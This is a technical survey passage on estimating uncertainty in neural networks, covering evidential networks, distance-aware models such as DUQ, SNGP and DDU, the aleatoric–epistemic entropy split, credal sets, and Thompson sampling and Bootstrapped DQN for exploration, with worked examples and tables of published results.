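In 2022, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued that minimizing a loss on ordinary labels does not reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The problem is easy to check with the loss functions in Sensoy and colleagues' paper, using one input whose label is A half the time and B the other half, and a network that can output any $\alpha$ for it.

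One candidate loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, is 0.69 for both (1, 1) and (50, 50), so minimizing it favors neither. The squared-error loss without the penalty is 0.667 for (1, 1) and 0.505 for (50, 50). It keeps falling as the evidence grows toward infinity, however many times the input appears in the training set.

Adding the penalty gives a finite answer. At the full weight, $\lambda=1$, the best output is about (1.12, 1.12), so $u$ is 0.89. At $\lambda=0.1$ it is (2.8, 2.8), and $u$ is 0.36. The number of examples does not affect either result, because every extra example adds equally to both parts of the loss. Even after a million examples of this input, $u$ would still be 0.89 at $\lambda=1$, which means near-total uncertainty. The estimate therefore depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

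In 2023 the same three researchers extended the argument, finding that no loss for such distributions could do what proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. Maohao Shen and colleagues argued in 2024 that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs than as estimators of epistemic uncertainty, and that the methods can be useful in practice even though their uncertainty estimates are poor.

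A real network shares its weights across all inputs, so its evidence may still be lower for unfamiliar inputs even though the loss does not require it. Prior networks avoid part of the objection because Malinin and Gales never expected labels alone to determine the precision. But a precision set by hand reflects the researcher's choice rather than the amount of data.

A stronger reply is to give the network better targets. In *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), Malinin, Gales and two colleagues concede that a prior network usually predicts less well than an ensemble, and propose training one network to reproduce the whole spread of an ensemble's predictions. The objection about labels does not apply, because each training input comes with several probability distributions whose disagreement the network can copy. This saves computation only at prediction time, since the ensemble must still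 be trained, and the network also copies any faults in the ensemble's uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe a third option, posterior networks, which estimate how densely the training data cover each region and lower the evidence where coverage is thin. This addresses a weakness of the basic evidential network, which has no built-in way to recognize an input far from its training data, and it doesn't require outliers for training.

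### Distance and feature collapse

Distance-aware models start from the location of the data. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, proposed deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). A network turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its *features*, and DUQ compares them with a stored centre $e_c$ for each class:

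$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\|W_cf(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $W_c$ is a trained matrix, $n$ is the length of $e_c$ and $\sigma$ is a length-scale. With $\sigma=0.1$, an average squared distance of 0.01 per coordinate gives 0.61, and 0.04 gives 0.14. The model predicts the class with the largest $K_c$ and uses that value as its confidence. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but here all the values can be close to zero, so the model can reject every class.

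This works only if unusual inputs have unusual features, which ordinary training does not ensure. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, and both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are usually between −3 and 3. A network can classify perfectly while ignoring $x_2$, but then (1, 1000) has the same features as (1, 0). Van Amersfoort and colleagues called this *feature collapse*. They note that one cannot tell from the training data whether it is a mistake. An extreme $x_2$ matters if it is a medical reading, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

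To prevent collapse, the features must follow distances between inputs within two limits:

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|,\qquad 0<L_1\le L_2.$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, while the upper limit stops a trivial change, such as faint pixel noise, from moving a familiar image far from its class. An upper limit alone is not enough, because a function that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

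DUQ encourages both properties by adding $\lambda\bigl(\|\nabla_x\sum_cK_c\|^2-1\bigr)^2$ to the loss, which pushes the gradient's size towards 1 from above and below. In a two-dimensional test, a version that penalized only large gradients stayed confident in regions far from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty does not act on every direction and collapse remains mathematically possible.

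Liu and colleagues used the structure of residual networks instead. Each block computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $a$ times the change in its input, with $a<1$, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between $1-a$ and $1+a$. For 12 blocks with $a=0.5$, the combined factor can be anywhere from 0.0002 to 130, so the guarantee is loose. Their method enforces the condition through *spectral normalization*, which rescales any weight matrix that stretches its inputs too much. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a network that has provable limits on how much it can shrink or stretch distances.

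### A Gaussian process or a density on top

Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The layer passes the features through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions to get a vector $\Phi$. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, and for class $k$ it has variance $\Phi^\top\hat\Sigma_k\Phi$, where

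$$\hat\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^N p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$$

and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for training example $i$. Every example adds to the sum, so the variance shrinks where data are plentiful. In a one-number version with $\Phi=1$ and $p=0.5$, the variance is 0.29 after ten examples and 0.04 after 100. The evidential loss failed to show exactly this dependence on the amount of data. A large variance flattens the class probabilities when the program averages the softmax over it.

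*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) found that the special output layers were unnecessary. The method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax measures aleatoric uncertainty. DUQ cannot make this distinction, because an ambiguous digit lies between two centres and so appears far from both.

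The table compares each method with deep ensembles, using results from that method's own paper for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images of house numbers. The SNGP scores are areas under the precision–recall curve rather than AUROC, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Ensemble size | Detection, method | Detection, ensemble | Accuracy, method (%) | Accuracy, ensemble (%) |
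|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 5 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| SNGP | 10 | 0.990 | 0.964 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| DDU | 5 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

SNGP, DDU and DUQ all matched or nearly matched ensembles at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar data, but none classified images as accurately. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, SNGP scored 0.905 and the ensemble it was compared with scored 0.888, while DDU scored 0.913 and its comparison ensemble scored 0.921. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, about a sixth of the ensemble's time. DUQ predicted about four times faster than an ensemble of five networks, but its gradient penalty made it take as long to train as all five.

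SNGP was also tested on the corrupted images that Ovadia and colleagues used in 2019. Its ECE was 0.090, close to the ensemble's 0.087 and far below the ordinary network's 0.153. But its accuracy was lower than the ensemble's (74.6% against 77.9%) and its NLL was higher (0.94 against 0.82). The ensemble therefore still gave better predictions under shift, though SNGP narrowed the gap with much less computation. Lakshminarayanan also co-wrote the SNGP paper.

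### Dependence on the network

These methods are sensitive to the details of the network. Mukhoti and colleagues' density estimate failed to separate ambiguous digits from pictures of clothes in two older architectures without residual connections. In their tests, SNGP was no better than an ordinary network at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.944. They measured SNGP's uncertainty by entropy, whereas Liu and colleagues used a score based on evidential deep learning, which probably explains part of the difference between the two groups' results.

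Outside researchers had trouble with DUQ on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training with the gradient penalty did not produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. DUQ worked after they switched to spectral normalization and tuned it carefully, but DDU was more stable and gave better final results. When trained on CIFAR-100, DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble.

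DDU uses density as a separate warning signal and does not change the class probabilities. A strange image can have a very low density and still get a softmax probability of 0.99, so an engineer has to choose a density threshold below which the system rejects the prediction. SNGP does change the probabilities. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the 2022 paper on SNGP, recommends using the distance to the decision boundary as well as the distance to the training data.

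By 2026 distance-aware models were better established than Dirichlet networks. Gillis and Trappenberg put DDU and DUQ in the top tier for OOD detection with little computation, and *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty estimation, includes both. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that a single network cannot represent disagreement between several solutions that fit the data equally well, and cite *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), which found that these estimates are sensitive to architecture and training choices. For evidential networks, they list the choice of penalty and the scale of the evidence as open difficulties. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves Dirichlet networks out of its comparison because there is no principled way to construct them from the predictions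 of an ordinary ensemble or Bayesian network.

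## What "epistemic uncertainty" meant in practice

Dropout, ensembles and Dirichlet networks all produce a number that researchers call epistemic uncertainty, and most of them compute it with the same formula. How well it measures a lack of knowledge depends on where the formula's predictions come from.

### The entropy split

Suppose a method produces $M$ lists of class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for one input, from ensemble members, dropout passes or posterior samples. Let $\bar p$ be their average and $H$ the entropy. Then

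$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

$I$ is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member. It is the average amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if someone revealed which member was right, and it is zero when all the members agree. Two ensembles of two networks can give the same prediction and very different splits, in nats (entropy with natural logarithms):

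| Probability of "cat" from each member | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

These two ensembles get the same score on any metric that uses only the averaged prediction, such as NLL or ECE. Disagreement's share of total uncertainty also depends on how uncertainty is measured. In the second row, it is 53% by entropy but 64% by the squared measure that Abe and colleagues used.

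### Two kinds of uncertainty in computer vision

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularized the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty in computer vision. It defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model "which can be explained away given enough data", and aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations.

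Their depth-estimation network predicts a depth and a variance for each pixel and trains on the Gaussian NLL, as the members of a deep ensemble do. A squared error at a pixel with a predicted variance of 7 counts a seventh as much as the same error at a pixel with a variance of 1, so the network can discount noisy pixels. The experiments used absolute rather than squared error. For classification, they added Gaussian noise of a learned size to the logits and averaged the softmax over many draws, which takes little extra computation. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from 50 dropout passes, which made prediction about 50 times slower on their network.

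Modelling either kind of uncertainty improved accuracy only slightly. In labelling the pixels of road scenes, the overlap with the correct regions was 67.1 for the ordinary network, 67.4 with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2 with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5 with both. On indoor scenes the four scores were 36.5, 37.1, 36.7 and 37.3. Kendall and Gal concluded that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, but that a system still needs it to recognize inputs unlike its training data. They supported this by varying the training set and then testing on indoor scenes (NYUv2), which neither outdoor training set contains:

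| Task and training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling, quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling, all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling, quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
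| Labelling, all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

(The depth figures are variances. For labelling, the aleatoric figure is an entropy and the epistemic one a variance of the logits, in thousandths.)

As the definition suggests, the epistemic figures fall on familiar scenes as the training set grows, and they are higher on indoor scenes. But training on all of CamVid instead of a quarter slightly raised the epistemic figure for labelling indoor scenes, from 10.9 to 11.8. Kendall and Gal wrote that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs, but it more than doubled in the labelling task. The depth network trained on all of Make3D had lower uncertainty on rooms, which were not in its training data, than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar outdoor scenes. An engineer therefore cannot reuse one network's threshold for "unfamiliar" inputs on another.

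### Risk, decisions and the 2019 explanation

In 2016, Ian Osband complained that the field confused risk with uncertainty. Even a coin known to be fair carries risk, because nobody can predict the next toss. Uncertainty arises when the coin's bias is unknown. Osband objected to dropout with a fixed rate on the same grounds, because the spread of its predictions need not shrink as data arrive. In 2018, Osband and colleagues wrote that many popular uncertainty estimates were poorly suited to problems in which each decision affects the next.

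Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separated the two for use in decisions. Their Bayesian network has an extra random input $z$, drawn afresh for each example, that stands for unobserved influences on the outcome. Uncertainty due to the weights counts as epistemic, and uncertainty due to $z$ and the output noise counts as aleatoric. When a controller plans a sequence of actions with costs $c_1,\dots,c_T$, its objective is the expected total cost plus the penalty

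$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl(\mathbb E[c_t\mid w]\bigr)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_w\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(c_t\mid w)\bigr]}.$$

The user sets $\beta$ to penalize epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the model, and $\gamma$ to penalize noise. The best weights depended on the task. In a simulated industrial plant, penalizing only epistemic uncertainty gave the best balance between cost and model error, and any penalty on noise made the results worse. In a wind turbine simulator, the best controllers also avoided noise, because turbulence strongly affects the cost.

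By 2019 researchers were also using "epistemic uncertainty" to explain benchmark results. Ovadia and colleagues attributed the better performance of ensembles and dropout under dataset shift to the fact that they take epistemic uncertainty into account, which temperature scaling of a single network does not do. Their experiments did not isolate this cause, because they compared the scores of averaged predictions. Averaging can improve those scores by raising accuracy, as Abe and colleagues later argued.

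### One input, several epistemic values

The entropy formula is exact, but its result depends on the predictions put into it. In the earlier model with two weights and one measurement of their sum, the epistemic variance at the input $(1,-1)$ is 2 under the exact posterior, 1 under mean-field inference and 0 for an ensemble with weight decay, although all three methods use the same model and data.

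Depeweg and colleagues found a similar effect in their own model. On small test problems, their preferred approximation split the uncertainty in much the same way as a long HMC run. As they moved the approximation towards standard variational inference, the epistemic part vanished, because the fitted model attributed more and more of the variation to $z$.

An ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can depend on an optimizer setting, the spread of the starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) considers linear models with more weights than examples, noiseless data and no weight decay. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the prior has standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance at any input is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the exact posterior variance. Starting weights with half the prior's standard deviation therefore give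 a quarter of the correct variance, whatever the data. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

The epistemic estimate also depends on the model family. When Kendall and Gal modelled aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in separate networks, the two estimates ranked pixels in nearly the same order. They suggested that when a network models only one kind, its estimate partly compensates for the missing one.

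### Can the two parts be separated?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods. Twelve of them produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions, so their predictive entropy can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12, where 1 would mean that both parts put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

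Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this share by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. Part of the remaining correlation comes from splitting total entropy into two parts. If the averaged prediction is 99% "cat" in a two-class problem, the total entropy is 0.056, so neither part can exceed that. Both parts are therefore low when predictions are confident, as they are for most images in a familiar test set.

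They also tested each kind of uncertainty directly. For aleatoric uncertainty, they checked whether estimates were higher on images that annotators disagreed about, and nearly all the methods' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether estimates could distinguish clean images from mildly corrupted ones. The corruption test is imperfect because blur also destroys information, which makes the label more ambiguous.

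The best detector of corrupted images was the Mahalanobis method, which measures an image's distance from the training data in the network's features. But it was the only method tuned on the corruptions used in the test, at the same strength, and it was no longer the best at the next strength up. Its estimates were almost unrelated to how much the annotators disagreed, and their rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. The two kinds of uncertainty can therefore be separated, but the separation came from two specialized estimators, not from splitting one ensemble's entropy.

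### When the members agree

An ensemble's epistemic estimate is useless if its members make the same mistakes. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this in networks that process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining each node's signals with those of its neighbours. When predicting traffic speeds on roads without sensors, one network had an NLL of 2.51 and an ensemble of five had 2.39. A forecast that gave every road the average speed, with a fixed spread, did better, at 1.37. The ensemble's speed estimates were more accurate than this fixed forecast, but its error bars were far too narrow.

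The ensembles beat the fixed forecast on the other seven datasets, but were only slightly better than single networks. Averaging raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% in well-known computer vision results. On two of the three regression tasks where Vieira and colleagues analysed the gain, removing the members' disagreement from the ensemble's variance barely changed the NLL, so nearly all the benefit came from a better average prediction. Ensembles of ten behaved the same way. Under dataset shift, where errors grew, the gain in NLL stayed below 3%.

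Their explanation is that combining signals from neighbours makes predictions smooth across the graph. Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the average *energy* of the predictions, meaning the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, the total epistemic variance satisfies

$$V\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the least energy that fits the training labels and $\lambda$ is smaller when some nodes have poor connections to the training nodes. Take three road sections in a row, with equal measured speeds on the outer two. Then $\mathcal E_{\min}=0$ and $\lambda=2$. With $\rho=0.02$, the variance on the middle section is at most 0.01, even if the true speed there is very different. The bound does not cover training dynamics, and a variational Bayesian network of the same type did better than the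 ensemble on the traffic task, with an NLL of 1.32.

Earlier reports of vanishing disagreement in classification mostly concerned very large networks or very large ensembles. Andreas Kirsch suggested in 2025 that a large network behaves like an ensemble of the smaller networks inside it. Two large networks would then differ less than two small ones, just as two averages of many measurements differ less than two single measurements.

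Young gives a case in which better training removes the disagreement. A hidden coin toss decides whether the label at input 1 is "cat" with probability 0.9 or 0.1. All the training data lie at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips whatever the toss. Someone who knew the toss would predict 90:10 or 10:90 at input 1, so the true epistemic part is 0.368 nats, as in the second row of the opening table. Young trained eight networks on many simulated datasets, each with its own toss. Without knowing the toss, the best prediction at input 1 is 50:50, and all eight networks converged on it during training. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. The predictions were right, but almost all the uncertainty was classed as noise. The theorem behind the experiment applies to networks trained on a whole population of datasets, not to an ordinary ensemble trained on one.

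Disagreement between ensemble members can be informative. In the El Niño study, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, disagreement and errors both rose as the simulated climate warmed. Disagreement was also lower in ensembles trained on more simulated years, as the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty implies.

### Uncertainty defined by a decision

In 2024 Freddie Bickford Smith, Tom Rainforth and colleagues proposed defining a prediction's uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve with it. The reducible part is the amount by which more information would lower that loss. This definition gives entropy for log loss and variance for squared error.

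Suppose one model gives a patient a 90% probability of disease and an equally plausible one gives 10%. If a missed disease and a needless treatment each count as a loss of 1, a doctor who relies on the average faces an expected loss of 0.5. Learning which model is right would lower it to 0.1. If a missed disease counts as a loss of 10, the doctor should treat the patient under either model, so learning which is right would not change the decision. The entropy split gives 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty in both cases, although resolving it lowers the expected loss by 0.4 in the first and not at all in the second.

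The approach gives the number a clear meaning, but someone has to specify the losses in advance, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. Faults in the predictions also affect the number. If all members of an ensemble agree, the calculated value of more information is zero, even if they are wrong.

Mucsányi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their benchmark, that engineers should choose an estimator for a specific task. Evidential networks, for example, were clearly the best at predicting which of their own classifications were correct. They lost that advantage when the test also counted accuracy on the images left after the least certain were set aside, because they were less accurate to begin with.

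### Sets of probabilities

Another proposal replaces the distribution over predictions with a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions that are all considered possible, with no probabilities assigned to them. Engineers can build one from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, then including every distribution within those limits. Members that give "cat" 0.9 and 0.1 produce a range from 0.1 to 0.9. One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, which is 0.368 here, the same as the mutual information.

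The two approaches give different results as the ensemble grows. Adding eight members that predict 0.5 reduces the mutual information to 0.07, because most members now agree, but leaves the range and its entropy difference unchanged. Supporters of credal sets argue that weighting a few networks equally assumes more knowledge than anyone has. But one badly trained member can widen the set, so some versions discard outliers.

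Wang and colleagues compared the two representations by building both from the same predictions, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the result. They used six underlying models and 14 benchmarks. Neither representation was better on every measure, and the choice of measure alone could change the result substantially. The differences were clearer in detecting out-of-distribution inputs than in deciding which predictions to withhold.

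A credal set built from an ordinary ensemble reflects only the differences between random starts. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) therefore train each member for a different assumed amount of dataset shift. Each member learns from a different number of the highest-loss examples in each minibatch. With five members and minibatches of 128, those numbers are 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128. Their method, CreDRO, beat deep ensembles and other credal methods at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at withholding doubtful medical predictions. The highest-loss examples may belong to groups that are rare in training and more common in use, but they may also be mislabelled, so the assumed shifts may not resemble the real ones.

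### Beyond two kinds

The most radical proposal is to give up the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Even Kendall and Gal's definitions depended on what an engineer is allowed to change, since their conference poster noted that more precise sensors can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Young recounts several later criticisms, including a 2023 survey's point that the source of uncertainty and whether it can be reduced are separate questions.

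Young proves that the field's usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual measure, mutual information. In a noiseless version of the hidden coin toss, the toss fully determines the label at input 1. The mutual information there is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, so all the uncertainty is epistemic by that measure. But data from input 0 never reduce it, so none of it is epistemic by the definition, though a single observation at input 1 removes it completely.

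A little overlap between the two regions does not help much. If one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, the uncertainty eventually disappears, but in the 90:10 version at least a quarter of it remains after 7,800 examples. More data of the same kind can even increase the mutual information, which rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats in another of Young's constructions as the dataset grew from 2 to 32 points.

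Young replaces the two categories with three: noise, uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. An engineer with a single epistemic number cannot tell whether to collect more data or different data. Calibration tests cannot show which is needed either, because a 50:50 forecast at input 1 is perfectly calibrated. The examples are deliberately simple, and Young concedes that few researchers would defend the literal definition. But Young argues that they still rely on it when they validate a method by showing that its epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, as Kendall and Gal did, or when they choose new training examples by mutual information.

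## Exploration and active learning as tests of uncertainty

A 50:50 forecast may reflect irreducible noise, or ignorance that one more observation would remove. Calibration tests cannot distinguish these cases, but tests in which a model chooses which data to collect can. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. The pound coin is fair. The dollar coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and nobody knows which.

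The right forecast for one toss of either coin is 50:50, so NLL, the Brier score and ECE cannot distinguish them. Suppose a player gets a point for each head in ten tosses and may switch coins at any time. Tossing only the pound coin earns 5 points on average, but trying the dollar coin first earns 7.25. If the dollar coin lands heads, the player keeps tossing it and scores 10. If it lands tails, the player switches and expects 4.5 points from the other nine tosses.

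Anyone who pays for labels faces a similar choice between noisy examples and unfamiliar ones.

### Thompson sampling

Researchers study such choices with *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. At each step a program, called the *agent*, picks one of several actions and observes only that action's reward. In a *contextual* bandit, it first receives relevant information, such as the features of a mushroom that it may eat or leave. *Regret* is the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward from always taking the best action. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so it may never try a better one. An *ε-greedy* agent takes a random action with small probability ε, whether or not it has anything left to learn.

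William Thompson proposed a different rule in 1933. *Thompson sampling* repeats three steps:

1. Draw one setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Take the action with the highest expected reward under those weights.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

The agent's chance of taking an action thus equals the probability, given the data so far, that the action is the best one. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike, so the agent explores less without needing a preset schedule.

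The draws in Thompson sampling must represent epistemic uncertainty alone. In their paper on randomized priors, Osband and colleagues consider an agent that already knows the odds for two actions. One gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives, say, 0.9. Correct Thompson sampling compares average rewards, so it always takes the second action. An agent that samples possible rewards instead will draw a 1 for the first action half the time and choose it, losing 0.2 per step on average, however long it plays.

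### Mushrooms and a small maze

Blundell and colleagues tested Bayes by Backprop on a bandit made from a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, and leaving any mushroom gives 0. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half the time and 5 otherwise, an average of −15. The agent drew its weights from the variational distribution and averaged two draws for each decision, which reduces exploration slightly.

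The greedy agent ate none of about the first 1,000 mushrooms, because an agent that expects eating to be bad never collects evidence that it is wrong. The agent with ε = 5% explored too much. If half the mushrooms are poisonous, choosing at random on 5% of them loses an average of 0.25 points per mushroom indefinitely. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both actions from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. The results are averages over five runs, and the experiment compared Bayes by Backprop only with greedy and ε-greedy agents.

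Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout in a simulated maze, where an agent with nine sensors gained reward for reaching red circles and lost it for reaching green ones. The agent made each decision using one pass through the network with a random dropout mask, which served as a draw from the posterior. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while an ε-greedy agent took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to the random moves it was still making after the ε-greedy agent had stopped exploring.

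A fixed dropout rate makes such a plateau likely. Osband and colleagues proved that, in a repeated choice between two actions with slightly different success rates, a fixed dropout rate makes regret grow in proportion to the number of steps. This happens because there is always some chance that a random mask removes the units that favour the better action. With a more reasonable posterior, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

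### The 2018 bandit comparison

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) ran a much broader test in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*. They turned eight real datasets into contextual bandits and gave every neural method a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Most methods appeared in three versions, one with settings guessed in advance and two tuned on particular datasets. The table shows the untuned versions on four datasets, which cover mushrooms, space shuttle readings, forest types and share prices. Regret is shown as a percentage of a random agent's regret, averaged over 50 runs. The ranks are for the whole suite, on which the random agent came 51st.

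| Agent | Average rank | Mushroom | Shuttle | Forest | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| Network with exact regression on its last layer | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Ten networks, one chosen at random | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| One network, ε-greedy | 23.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| One network, greedy | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 |
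| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 |

Bayes by Backprop did well on the mushroom data, as it had in 2015, but had twice the greedy network's regret on the forest-type data. Untuned dropout also ranked below the greedy network, which makes no deliberate attempt to explore. Tuning dropout on the mushroom data improved its rank to 20.3, but engineers seldom have access to a new problem in advance. The simplest method, a linear model with exact uncertainty, ranked best in the table. It cannot describe the shuttle data well, but on most of the other datasets its exact uncertainty made up for the limits of a linear fit.

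Much of the trouble came from unfinished training. A bandit agent has to update its model every few steps, and variational inference converges slowly. Riquelme and colleagues checked this on linear models, where a formula gives the best mean-field solution. Bayes by Backprop improved with longer training but never reached that solution, and this gap was far larger than the one between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior.

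Overconfidence, the usual complaint about mean-field inference, did not explain the failures. In a simulation with 20 linear actions, the mean-field solution had lower regret than the exact posterior. Another approximation, which kept each weight's exact variance but dropped the correlations, did much worse as the number of weights grew. It overestimates the variance of sums the agent has already measured, so the agent keeps exploring them. In the two-weight model from the section on variational inference, the variance of the measured sum is 0.67 under the exact posterior, 1 under mean-field inference and 1.33 under this approximation.

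Agents also choose their own data, so errors can reinforce themselves. An agent may get stuck on one poor action and learn a lot about it. Its approximate posterior may then be close to the exact posterior for the data it collected, even though its regret is already very high.

The *wheel bandit* was an artificial problem built to require exploration. Each context is a random point in a disc, and there are five actions. One always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1, except in a thin outer ring, where one of them gives about 50. If the ring begins at 95% of the radius, it contains about 10% of the contexts. Exact regression on the last layer was probably the best method here, with a little over a tenth of the regret of greedy networks, dropout or the ensemble. The networks in the ensemble probably agreed too much and kept choosing the safe action.

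### Exploring over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns by moving each estimate towards a target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1. The original DQN explored using the ε-greedy rule.

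Random moves rarely reach a reward that lies many steps away. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested agents on a chain of $N$ states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. An agent that explores without a plan needs at least $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to master the chain, which is 611 episodes for 20 states and more than half a million for 30.

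*Bootstrapped DQN* divides the last part of the network into $K$ separate heads, each with its own estimate of $Q$ and its own targets. The agent picks one head at random for each episode and follows it throughout. If that head gives a high value to an unvisited state, the agent may spend the whole episode trying to reach it. Within 2,000 episodes, Bootstrapped DQN was the only agent that could handle long chains of states. Two variants with the same heads failed, one that picked a new head at every step and one that followed a majority vote. Besides good uncertainty estimates, the agent therefore needed to commit to one guess for several steps.

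On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human performance about 30% faster than DQN on average, although its best scores were similar to DQN's. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, DQN found no reward in 200 million frames. The agent with ten heads found the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn from the experience.

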